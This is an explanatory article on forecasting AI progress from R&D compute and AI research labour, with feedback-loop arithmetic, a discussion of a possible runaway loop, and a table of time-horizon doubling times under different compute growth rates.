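The formula also implies that, if compute stayed the same, AI would have to increase research labour about 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress. Anthropic has claimed a similar gain, a fourfold increase in its employees' productivity. Taken literally, this means that the company would be equally happy with no AI help if each technical employee did four hours of work for every hour they do now. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that AI was very unlikely to be helping that much. If that is right, something besides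 AI labour probably contributed to any doubling of the speed of progress.

However, more compute accelerates progress only if compute grows faster than before. In Whitfill's theory, experimental compute must grow steadily just to keep progress at a constant rate, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Anthropic's total computing bill grew 4.3× in the first nine months of 2026, close to its average growth since 2023. Unless the share of that bill that went to research rose, Tadepalli's explanation would account for less of the acceleration than it seems to. Anthropic has not published that share.

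### Could AI research make up for slower compute growth?

If AI can replace research labour, progress depends less on compute, but it won't necessarily keep accelerating. In the version of the theory with human researchers, labour has a weight of 0.67 in research and experimental compute has a weight of 0.33. Suppose AI did all the labour and a 10% improvement in efficiency also provided 10% more AI labour. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, the extra labour would eventually improve efficiency by another 6.4%, the next round by 4.1%, and so on. Including the initial 10%, the improvements would add up to about 27%, nearly three times the original gain, but the feedback would fade without more compute.

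The result is very different if λ ÷ β is above about 1.5, because each round is then larger than the last. Epoch AI suggests that common estimates of λ ÷ β are several times too low because they assume that better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability by only 3× per year. The Epoch AI author's best guess is 10× per year, with a range of 2× to 50×.

But the same essay says the estimates may be too high, because some innovations help more as models get larger, so part of what looks like software progress comes from larger training runs. In one experiment, replacing an older type of network with a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3×10^16 FLOP. Researchers who could not train larger models would miss much of that gain. They might also fail to recognize good ideas, because many methods that work in small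 tests don't work in large ones. The author therefore considers a runaway loop less likely, though still possible.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's computing was also still growing quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about research at a company whose computing is not.

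### Which compute should forecasters use?

R&D compute is a better starting point for forecasts several years ahead than the size of the largest training run. It includes the experiments that produced reasoning models, and forecasters who used it in 2025 would have seen that OpenAI was not investing less in progress, even though its final training runs were smaller. Whitfill and colleagues also expect forecasts based on R&D compute to be more accurate than those based on training compute alone.

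Forecasters should still track final runs separately. The simplified equation is exact if final runs and experiments grow at the same rate, or if a developer splits its compute almost equally between them, given λ ÷ β of about 0.95. OpenAI met neither condition in 2025, when final runs were a small and probably shrinking share of its compute. Moving compute back to a large final run could later bring a burst of progress that total compute would not predict.

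A slowdown in R&D compute itself would be a clearer test of the competing views. The table uses the study's numbers. The middle column assumes that experiments alone limit research. The last column includes labour and assumes that AI keeps increasing it by 4× per year.

| Growth of R&D compute per year | Time for the horizon to double, compute only | Time for the horizon to double, with growing AI labour |
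|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.5× | 10 months | 9 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1.5× | 23 months | 13 months |

If R&D compute grows 2× per year, going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon to one working month (about 167 hours) would take 4.3 years if progress depends only on compute, or 3.2 years if growing AI labour also contributes. At the pace of progress from o1 to Opus 4.6, it would take about 13 months.

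Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a 4.6× rise in the capacity to run AI agents, so labour growth of 4× per year is plausible for now. But more than half of that rise, on a logarithmic scale, came from added computing capacity. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so if the supply of chips grew more slowly, AI labour probably would too. The true figures would then move towards the middle column.

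Epoch AI points out that a company with a flat budget can keep adding chips for years, so even a sharp slowdown in compute growth would not stop progress. The 1.5× row is close to what better chips alone would provide, and at that rate the horizon would still double in about two years without any help from AI labour.
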